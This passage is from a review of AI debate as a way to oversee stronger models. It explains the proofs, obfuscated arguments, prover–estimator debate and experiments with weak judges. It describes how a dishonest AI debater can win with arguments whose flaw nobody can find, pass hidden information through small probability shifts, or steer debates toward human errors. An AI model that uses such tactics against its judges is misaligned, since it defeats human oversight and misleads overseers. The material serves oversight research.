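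The results also cover tasks where Alice proposes a plan and then argues that it will work, but the efficiency guarantee doesn't include the work of finding the plan. The players must also be able to predict human judgements accurately and write out their reasoning in steps that a person could check. Without those steps, a dishonest player may be able to produce an argument whose flaw the honest player can't feasibly find. Theorists call this an obfuscated argument.

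In a later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. They consider a circuit, which is a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 to identify the gate Bob means, one for its output and two for its inputs. In a real debate, though, reading a single bit might mean settling a hard question of judgement.

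### What the theorems imply for reward

Brown-Cohen and colleagues restate their 2023 theorems as claims about a game in which a player's average payoff is its chance of winning. If developers reward a winning verdict with 1 and a losing one with 0, the theorems describe the training signal. When human answers are fixed, an honest player with the correct answer always earns 1. When people disagree, that player averages at least 0.6 whatever its opponent does, and the opponent averages at most 0.4.

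These limits also hold at equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because a player with the true answer who was earning less than 0.6 could earn more by switching to the honest strategy. If a proposer's true answer earns 0.6 and its false one 0.4, the training update makes the true answer more likely. Repeating the debate widens the gap. A false answer with a 40% chance of winning each debate would win a majority of 101 debates only about 2% of the time.

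The reward favours correct answers but doesn't fully determine how a player argues for them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that the version with polling tolerates small errors in Alice's probabilities. She can shift each one slightly to convey information unrelated to the question while barely changing her chance of winning. Each shift reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes that Bob also look for errors that persist over several rounds, which reduces how much she can convey this way but doesn't eliminate it.

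### Whether training finds the honest strategy

A theorem about equilibrium doesn't show that training will reach one. Irving and colleagues described a cycle that could prevent it. Both players learn to be honest, so they stop getting practice at spotting lies and lose the skill. Then one of them starts lying again and wins. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes proving that a system is safe at equilibrium, then gathering experimental evidence that training has reached that equilibrium.

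In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory assumes the players already know how the judge will rule, whereas in training they have to learn this from the verdicts. One of their examples has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. The judge rules correctly if the proposer uses the strong argument, but accepts whatever answer the critic gives if the proposer uses the weak one. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the critic then agrees, the proposer wins every round and never has a reason to change.

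The agreeable critic is optimal by the usual worst-case standard, because no critic can beat a proposer that always uses the strong argument. Lechner and colleagues suggest judging critics by regret instead, which counts only the losses a critic could have avoided. A critic that always contradicts the proposer has no regret, and it keeps the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5, however long training lasts. Ordinary reinforcement learning would probably discourage the agreeable critic too, because it never wins against the weak argument. The example is more useful as evidence of a flaw in the worst-case standard than as a prediction about real training.

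Even with regret as the standard, they found a case where competing players may be wrong half the time, while cooperating players make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers try cooperation. Irving and colleagues had considered rewarding both players for honesty, but warned that the players might agree on a consistent set of lies. The cooperating players in the proof avoid this because their goal is to minimise real mistakes. A reward based on the judge's verdicts can't directly give a model that goal.

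### When the judge is wrong

These theorems define the correct answer as the one human judgement would support if people checked every step. Polling can deal with random disagreement, but not with a mistake that most people share, because the theorems would count that mistake as the truth. Debate makes shared mistakes more damaging because the result can depend on a single judgement. In the prime-counting game, the judge checks only one number, so if the debate ends on 27 and the judge believes that 27 is prime, Alice's false total wins even if the judge is right about all the other numbers. Training a player to win rewards it for steering the debate towards such a number.

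Lechner and colleagues show that wrong verdicts in debate can cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. In ordinary online learning, a label gives the learner the answer after each attempt, and k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes over a long run. Debaters see only the verdicts. For some problems where the best learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. The players in this result cooperate, so competition doesn't cause the extra mistakes.

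The UK AI Security Institute's post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a partial remedy for cases where people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may overrule the human answers on up to that fraction of questions, which he chooses by a fixed rule. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors that size, at least if both players have unlimited computing power.

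The difficulty is deciding which questions to measure ε on. If people are wrong about one everyday question in a thousand, trained debaters might steer most of their debates to the questions people get wrong. Developers can read the transcripts to see which questions the debaters end up asking. But to measure how often people get those questions wrong, developers would need the correct answers, and many of the questions have no answer key.

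## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find, and prover–estimator debate

Debate can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes, because someone still has to show the judge where the error is. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest players can often build obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither player can feasibly locate. They had been testing the 2018 debate game on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges, and had found remedies for several simpler tricks but not for obfuscated arguments. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning suited, so they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know which part of the argument was now in dispute.

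### Passing off a composite number as prime

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. Their example is easier to follow with 91, which is 7 × 13.

A player can prove that 91 is composite, meaning not prime, without knowing its factors. If an odd number x is prime, dividing 2^(x−1) by x leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime. Practical tests refine this idea and run quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits, but they generally don't reveal the factors.

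Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime anyway. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 91 is about 9.5, so she only has to defend the claim that no number from 2 to 9 divides 91. As in the prime-counting game, she splits this into two claims, that there is no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9, and keeps splitting whichever half Bob disputes until one number is left. If Bob picks the half containing 7 all three times, the judge divides 91 by 7 and Alice loses. If he picks the wrong half even once, everything Alice says from then on is true, and she wins. Bob catches her in one debate out of eight if he guesses each time.

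With 91, Bob could try all eight numbers. For RSA-2048, there are about 2^1024 candidates, and he would have to guess correctly about 1,024 times in a row. His test proves that Alice's conclusion is false, but to know which half to dispute each time, he would have to factor the number. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so her false argument takes her almost no work to produce. Doubly-efficient debate helps only when the players can carry out every step of the argument, and nobody can carry out 2^1024 divisions.

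Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat a real debate. Bob could present his own proof that the number is composite and explain that checking the proof is far easier than searching for factors. The judge might then accept that Alice would have exposed any flaw in Bob's proof, whereas Bob could easily miss a flaw in hers.

### Obfuscation in ordinary arguments

The physics debates had no such giveaway. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for defending a wrong answer. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and it must be substantial enough to support the wrong answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends the subclaim in the same way. After ten independent subclaims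 of this kind, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, even though each has about a 50% chance of being true.

Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out about 30 claims for one honest argument about a physics question and had still covered less than half of what they needed. The debaters' largest disagreement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. An expert may also know the answer from experience but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

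These examples show that people can construct obfuscated arguments, but not how often trained models would produce them. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### What happens to the reward

Suppose Alice's false argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and Bob can only guess which. If the judge examines the step he names, Alice wins 99.9% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a win, she earns 0.999 on average for the false argument and 1 for a true one. Developers would see the false argument lose only about once in 1,000 debates. Bob earns 0.001 on average when he correctly insists that the conclusion is wrong, so training gives him almost no reason to do so.

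The usual instructions to a critic don't help when nobody can find an argument's flaw. In one prompt, Kenton and colleagues ask Bob for "the single, outcome-changing error" in Alice's solution. If Bob knows the answer is wrong but can't find the error, he has nothing to submit.

If Bob could win by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, he could defeat every long argument, including the true ones. Whether the argument is true or flawed, the judge sees a complicated argument, one player who says it's sound and another who says some unknown step must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that developers can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws.

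### How prover–estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, present a game that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. They designed it with Georgios Piliouras. Alice is the prover, and Bob, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of her argument is to be true. The game works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under discussion is true.
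2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
4. The judge checks whether these new probabilities fit Bob's earlier one, and Alice wins or loses her bet.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the game returns to step 2.
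6. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge rules directly on whether the current claim is true, which settles the last bet.

Alice's average payoff in round k comes down to

r^k × s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability for the current claim and v is the probability that his new estimates imply for it. In the last round, v is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. The number s is +1 if Alice said that p was too low, −1 if she said it was too high and 0 if she said it was about right. The stakes grow by a factor of r > 2 each round. Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if a random draw using Bob's first probability matches her answer, which gives her an incentive to choose an answer that an honest Bob would consider likely.

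### Why an honest prover wins

Suppose Alice makes a true claim and supports it with three sound, independent pieces of evidence. The claim holds if at least two of them hold. Bob lies and says the claim is only 20% likely, and Alice bets that this is too low.

If Bob now gives each piece of evidence an honest-looking 90%, the chance that at least two hold is 97.2%, far from 20%, and Alice gains about 0.77 × r. To stay consistent, Bob has to reduce each probability to about 29%. Alice then picks one piece and again bets that his estimate is too low. The judge finds that the evidence is sound, and she gains 0.71 × r². Bob can delay being caught, but the stakes are higher when it happens. With a large enough r, Alice's last gain exceeds anything she lost before.

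This works only if Bob can't split his lie into small errors across many subclaims. Suppose instead that Alice's claim needed 100 subclaims to be true at once. Bob could give each a probability of 98.4% and again arrive at 20% for the whole claim. He would be wrong by only 1.6 percentage points on each subclaim, so Alice could win very little by challenging one.

Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore require Alice's argument to be stable, meaning small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't cause large errors in the probability of the main claim. With three independent pieces of evidence, an error of 10 points in each shifts the conclusion by only 2.8 points. Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim she uses. The protocol's completeness result is that, under these conditions, an honest Alice can guarantee herself some reward whatever Bob does.

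### Why a dishonest prover gains nothing

The soundness result covers cases where Alice lies, including with an obfuscated argument. In the earlier example, Alice claims that 91 is prime, and we now assume that neither player can do the divisions. Alice says that none of the ranges 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9 contains a factor. Bob knows that 91 is composite and that exactly one of these ranges contains a factor, but he doesn't know which one.

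Bob gives the first range a 3/4 chance of having no factor. If the first range has none, the factor must be in one of the other three, so he gives the second a 2/3 chance of having none. In the same way, he gives the third 1/2 and the last 0. The product is 0, which matches his opening estimate that the number has no chance of being prime, so the judge finds no inconsistency.

Alice's only remaining option is to bet against one of the estimates. If she bets that 3/4 is too low for the first range, she gains 1/4 when the range has no factor and loses 3/4 when it has one. As far as she can tell, there is a 75% chance that it has no factor, so her average gain is zero. Betting the other way also averages zero. Bob hasn't found the flaw, but Alice can't exploit that because she doesn't know where it is either.

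The odds in real arguments aren't this simple, so the general proof relies on computational indistinguishability. Two sets of answers are indistinguishable to Alice if every test she can feasibly run gives nearly the same average result on both. The proof builds Bob's estimates in steps, starting with equal probability for every combination of answers. Each step takes a test that Alice could use to tell his estimates from the truth and adjusts the estimates to defeat it. After a limited number of steps, no such test remains, and her bets earn close to nothing.

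Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a reasonably small strategy for Bob exists, and training still has to find it. The size limit in the proof includes a factor of 2^(2q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for three subclaims and about a million for ten, so Alice has to use only a few per round. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asks whether the proof's guarantee is too weak to matter in practice.

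Together, the two results make honesty the best choice for Alice if Bob responds as well as he can to whatever strategy she adopts. This leader-and-follower arrangement is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. To imitate it in training, developers would update Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that her reward came from debates against an opponent who had adapted to her strategy. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice might still be wrong on some.

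Stability matters only for completeness. If Alice can't find a stable argument, a true answer may earn her no more reward than a false one, but lying still gains her nothing. The protocol would then be safe in this respect but of little use for training.

### Which arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports each human judgement at the bottom of the argument. Their construction replaces each of these judgements with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. But it is hard to know whether the pieces are independent. Three studies that are each 90% reliable give 97.2% confidence in the majority if their errors are unrelated, but only 90% if all three rely on the same dataset and are always wrong together.

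Many ordinary arguments don't qualify. A mathematical proof, like the contract with 10,000 clauses, fails if a single part is wrong. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praises the proofs but writes that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post. She saw the hard part as getting a judge to accept honest arguments that look the same as obfuscated ones. She had never doubted that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

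*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes stability easier to measure. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims, but she has to say whether each one is true or false. Bob can object that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. The debate then continues on the subclaim he picked.

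The measure of sensitivity, ρ, is called fractional block sensitivity. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are lies. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of choosing a lie is at least 17 in 66, or about 1 in 3.9, so ρ is about 3.9 here. If every subclaim rests on another argument of the same kind, Bob has to choose a false subclaim at each level, and his chance of doing so through d levels is at least 1/ρ^d.

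| Alice's argument | ρ | Debates needed, on average, to catch a lie three levels deep |
|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and she says all 99 do | 2.0 | 8 |
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and she says 66 do | 3.9 | 59 |
| Most of 99 papers must support the claim, and she says 50 do | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 subclaims must be true | 99 | 970,299 |

These are worst cases, in which Alice tells as few lies as she can. The table shows why debate suits a broad body of evidence but not a long chain of reasoning. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would change if a single judgement were different.

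Their protocol handles the same class of arguments as prover–estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. The protocol is also simpler to follow, because Bob's probabilities come from a standard calculation rather than from a strategy that training has to discover.

The reward from one debate is still a weak signal. In the second row of the table, a lying Alice may win 58 debates out of 59. An honest Alice always wins if the judge is reliable, so developers could repeat the debate and reject her answer after a single loss. About 270 repeats would catch the lie 99% of the time. But if the judge made independent mistakes on just 1% of the final claims, this rule would also reject about 93% of true answers. Developers would instead have to base their decision on how often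 Alice loses, which takes more debates.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Even with an honest Bob helping the judge, the number of human judgements needed to find the flaw grows in proportion to ρ^d, so a cleverer protocol of this kind can't make the flaws in the last two rows practical to find. Barnes hopes a protocol could instead detect when the players would easily know which part of an argument was wrong. For example, mathematicians can often dismiss a false lemma quickly, even though a full proof would be long and fragile.

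The guarantee for prover–estimator debate also assumes that Alice can't know things Bob doesn't. Irving says in the comments that the players should be the same model or similar ones, because a stronger Alice could steer the argument into areas where Bob can't defend himself. He suggests letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the material she worked from. The protocol also doesn't correct systematic human bias, which Irving calls a big issue.

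### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of prover–estimator debate. Alice and Bob began as separate copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. At the end of each debate, a much more capable model, either gpt-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final subclaim several times and took a majority vote.

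Bob did not clearly improve. His accuracy stayed around 60%, and the error in his probabilities rose and fell without settling. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Runs with models of three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the 3B model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob put nearly every probability close to 50%, even though he could read the passage.

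Guan and Hou say that the players converged to degenerate strategies, which either exploited Bob's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. Their measurements support only the second description, because training barely changed Alice's behaviour, so she can't have learned to exploit Bob. The KL divergence between the trained Alice and the original model stayed almost flat, and Guan and Hou note that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. Alice received an update only once every five rounds, so she had at most 20 updates in a run of 100 rounds.

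The game they trained also differs from the one in the 2025 proofs:

| | Prover–estimator debate | Guan and Hou's version |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's role | An opponent who may lie | A trusted estimator |
| Bob's reward | The negative of Alice's | Higher the closer his probabilities are to the checker's verdicts |
| Alice's reward | Bets on the direction of Bob's errors, with rising stakes | Finding subclaims that Bob misjudges, and reaching correct answers |
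| Comparison of Bob's estimates between rounds | Yes | None described |

These changes remove parts of the game that the proofs rely on. For instance, without the comparison between rounds, Bob isn't penalized for contradicting himself. Guan and Hou also treat repeated checks of the final subclaim as a way to meet the stability condition. Repeated checks can make that verdict more reliable, but they don't change how much the main claim depends on each subclaim, which is what the stability condition is about.

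They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, because training may not reach the equilibrium. But this experiment can't separate that problem from simpler explanations, and small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts from the checker are among the limitations they list. Models that can't write relevant subclaims would fail at almost any version of the game. Kenton and colleagues trained at a larger scale on a simpler game and found that debate training can change a model's behaviour.

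The experiment also did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that prover–estimator debate is meant to solve. Guan and Hou recommend first making the checker reliable and training Bob to give accurate probabilities, then trying arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Pfau has suggested a debate about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, in which only the debaters can see the book. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the judge couldn't settle the question by checking the mathematics. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau says it is unclear what would count as independent evidence for that.

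## Does a critic help a weak judge grade answers correctly?

Researchers can test part of the case for debate without training any model. They take questions with known answers, have people or models argue about them, and count how often a less informed judge picks the correct answer. The judge's accuracy shows how good the training signal would be at the start of training. This accuracy depends heavily on what the judge can see.

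### Human judges and hidden stories

Most of the early tests used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and pick supporting quotations. Judges then had 90 seconds to look at the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but adding the arguments did not clearly improve their accuracy further.

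One possible reason was that neither argument replied to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time after reading both rounds and 74.8% of the time with no arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

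Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the expert had no opponent. Dishonest consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, often by holding back the passage that would have settled the question. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage.

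Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges 78% accurate in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. In consultancies, where it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. It was also a weak opponent in debates, where about a third of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations.

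*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported better results with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the most persuasive one. The table compares accuracy across these experiments.

| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | Limited time | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
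| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | Quotations only | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People | Quotations only | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also asked their human judges how confident they were. Discarding verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Developers could do something similar in training by giving no reward when the judge's confidence is low. But this depends on the judge's confidence being accurate. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

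All of these judges began with little idea of the answer, because the stories were fictional. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers factual claims on which people often already hold views. Both human and model judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Model judges with a human persona reached 78.5% accuracy when the debaters knew the persona, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

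### Why hidden text flatters debate

When the judge can't read the story, the debaters help partly by finding relevant passages. Suppose the question is whether the captain survives, and one sentence near the end describes his funeral. The honest debater quotes that sentence, software confirms that the quotation is genuine, and the judge has the answer without weighing any arguments.

When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate, because a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story. When debaters could submit only quotations, the judges became more accurate, so the arguments were helping the dishonest side more than the honest one.

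A judge who hasn't read the story is also a weak baseline. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the whole text, compared with 76% when it judged debates. If developers can show the judge the text, they should do that instead of using debate. In many training tasks, the judge can already see everything and lacks only the skill to evaluate it. Elasky and Nakasako wrote in February 2026 that debate's advantage disappears when the judge has full access to the text.

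Letting the judge check a few facts doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more accurate. In an informal test in April 2026, models judged debates about invented worlds, and some could ask yes-or-no questions of another model that had read the worlds' descriptions. Judges allowed one, two or five questions sided with the dishonest debater more often than judges allowed none. Some worded a question about an honest claim so strictly that the other model answered "no". Others confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

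### Weak model judges on nine tasks

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports debates on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images, the judge could see everything the debaters could.

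Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks, but the fairer comparison is with a judge that answers alone. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate, while Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself and so was as capable as the debaters. On the tasks where an article was hidden, every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

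In open consultancy, a model argues unopposed for the answer it prefers. It convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In a matching form of debate, where the model faced an opponent, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected somewhat more right ones. Where the judge could see everything, these effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy stayed about the same. Catching more wrong answers could still help in training, because a policy learns from the wrong answers that a judge accepts.

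Debaters in these experiments could argue however they liked within a length limit, unlike players in the stricter games that come with proofs. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this free-form kind of debate.

### A critic that can agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) tested a version of debate in which neither debater has to defend an answer it judges wrong. The critic, another copy of the proposer's model, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker judge, which sees the whole problem and solution, labels the solution correct or incorrect.

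The experiments used two kinds of task that a program can check. CodeContests+ supplied 976 competitive programming problems with test cases. ARC-AGI-2 supplied 120 visual puzzles, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right new grid. The stronger model solved more problems than its judge in all five pairings, but its lead varied a lot. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems and its judge 65.2%. On the puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge 12.5%.

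Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which penalises a judge for accepting nearly everything. For correct answers, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A second F1 does the same for wrong answers and rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 60% accurate, but its F1 is 0.75 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. A judge that accepts 50 of the correct answers and rejects 25 of the wrong ones is 75% accurate. Its two F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.67, so its macro-F1 is 0.73.

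The table gives the macro-F1 for each pairing. In "answer only", the judge saw the problem and the solution but no arguments, which is the setup closest to an ordinary AI judge. In consultancy, the proposer also defended its solution.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
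| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the last two. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing was partly due to the judge's instructions, which told it to be sceptical and made it reject too many correct answers in consultancy. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points, still well beyond what chance would explain.

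Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three pairings that improved, while false negatives barely changed. These figures appear to be shares of all the answers. Based on the accuracy figures they later posted, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by roughly 23 to 29 points.

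Debate also narrows the gap between score and accuracy that Zhou measured. In the larger Qwen pairing, 73.7% of the solutions were correct. The judge accepted 86.4% after consultancy and 79.0% after debate, so the gap shrank from 12.7 points to 5.3.

### Better critics and judges that check

In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the problems and, as critics, judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Because every pairing had this advantage, it doesn't by itself explain why their results differed.

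Elasky and colleagues instead identify two conditions. One is that the critic must tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic's macro-F1 was only 0.7 points higher than the judge's, and in the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly lower, so the judge in either pairing had little to gain from the critic's opinion.

The judge also has to check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. One programming problem asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number, s. The proposer's program rejected s only when it was smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached by attaching all the other nodes directly to the root. With three nodes, the root's subtree has size 3 and the other two have size 1, for a total of 5, so s = 3 is impossible, but the program did not reject it.

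Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, use an example to show that a good objection can replace a hard problem with a much smaller one. Without a critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and accepted a program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input on which the program would fail, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, traced the input and rejected the program.

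In one reported failure, the critic correctly told the gpt-oss judge that a program worked for every input except n = 0. The judge wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, though the code contained no such case, and then confidently dismissed the objection.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict and recorded whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairings that improved, judges checked in at least 91% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the smaller Qwen judge checked in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

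Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one failure alone would be enough to spoil debate. There is also evidence that the successful judges weren't checking carefully. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 rewrite of the post, compares each judge's recall when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466, the biggest drop of the three pairings listed. Some of that drop is probably because critics make mistakes on harder problems, but the authors concede that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

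In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own. If the judge is mostly copying, developers could get similar labels by asking the stronger model directly. The weak judge would then add little protection against a strong model whose judgement developers don't trust.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before using debate. This is practical for code, where tests supply the labels, but harder for work such as a research plan. It is not yet known whether a critic helps a judge find flaws in that kind of work.

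### Little gain from rebuttals

Letting the players reply to each other made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94% to 99% of the solutions. The DeepMind researchers also found no benefit from three rounds over one. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, extra rounds didn't help GPT-4-Turbo and made GPT-3.5, a weaker judge, less accurate. For grading existing answers, one critique seems to be enough, and it uses much less compute than a full debate.

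The June version of the post added olympiad-style mathematics problems and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. With the gpt-oss pairing, the judge scored 0.682 in mathematics under consultancy and 0.746 under debate, although debate had not improved this pairing's score in code. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer. Consultancy had lowered its score by persuading it to accept bad solutions, and debate only brought the score back to about the answer-only level. With the smaller Qwen pairing, the judge scored 0.575 in mathematics under full debate, compared with 0.625 when it saw only the answer.

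Math problems graded only on the final answer pose another difficulty. Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through steps that made no sense. A critic that correctly objects to such a step can lead the judge to reject a correct answer. Elasky and colleagues suggest using problems with a marking scheme, so that the judge can rule on each step.

### Objections to the experiment

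A commenter on the post objected that this wasn't adversarial debate and sounded like "a scaffolded grader", an ordinary judge with some extra help. The critic chooses its own side and both players can win, whereas the players are opponents in the game Irving and colleagues proposed.

The authors agreed that their game was not adversarial. They had let the critic choose whether to disagree because forcing it to would make the comparison less fair to consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. For training, they propose rewarding the winner and penalising the loser when the players disagree. When the players agree, neither would be rewarded, and both would be penalised if they were wrong. Without an answer key, though, the judge would have to notice when both players were wrong, and a judge that copies the critic is unlikely to.

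The same commenter worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. A judge that accepts half the answers at random can score higher than one that accepts 90% at random, so debate might seem to help only because it makes the judge reject more answers.

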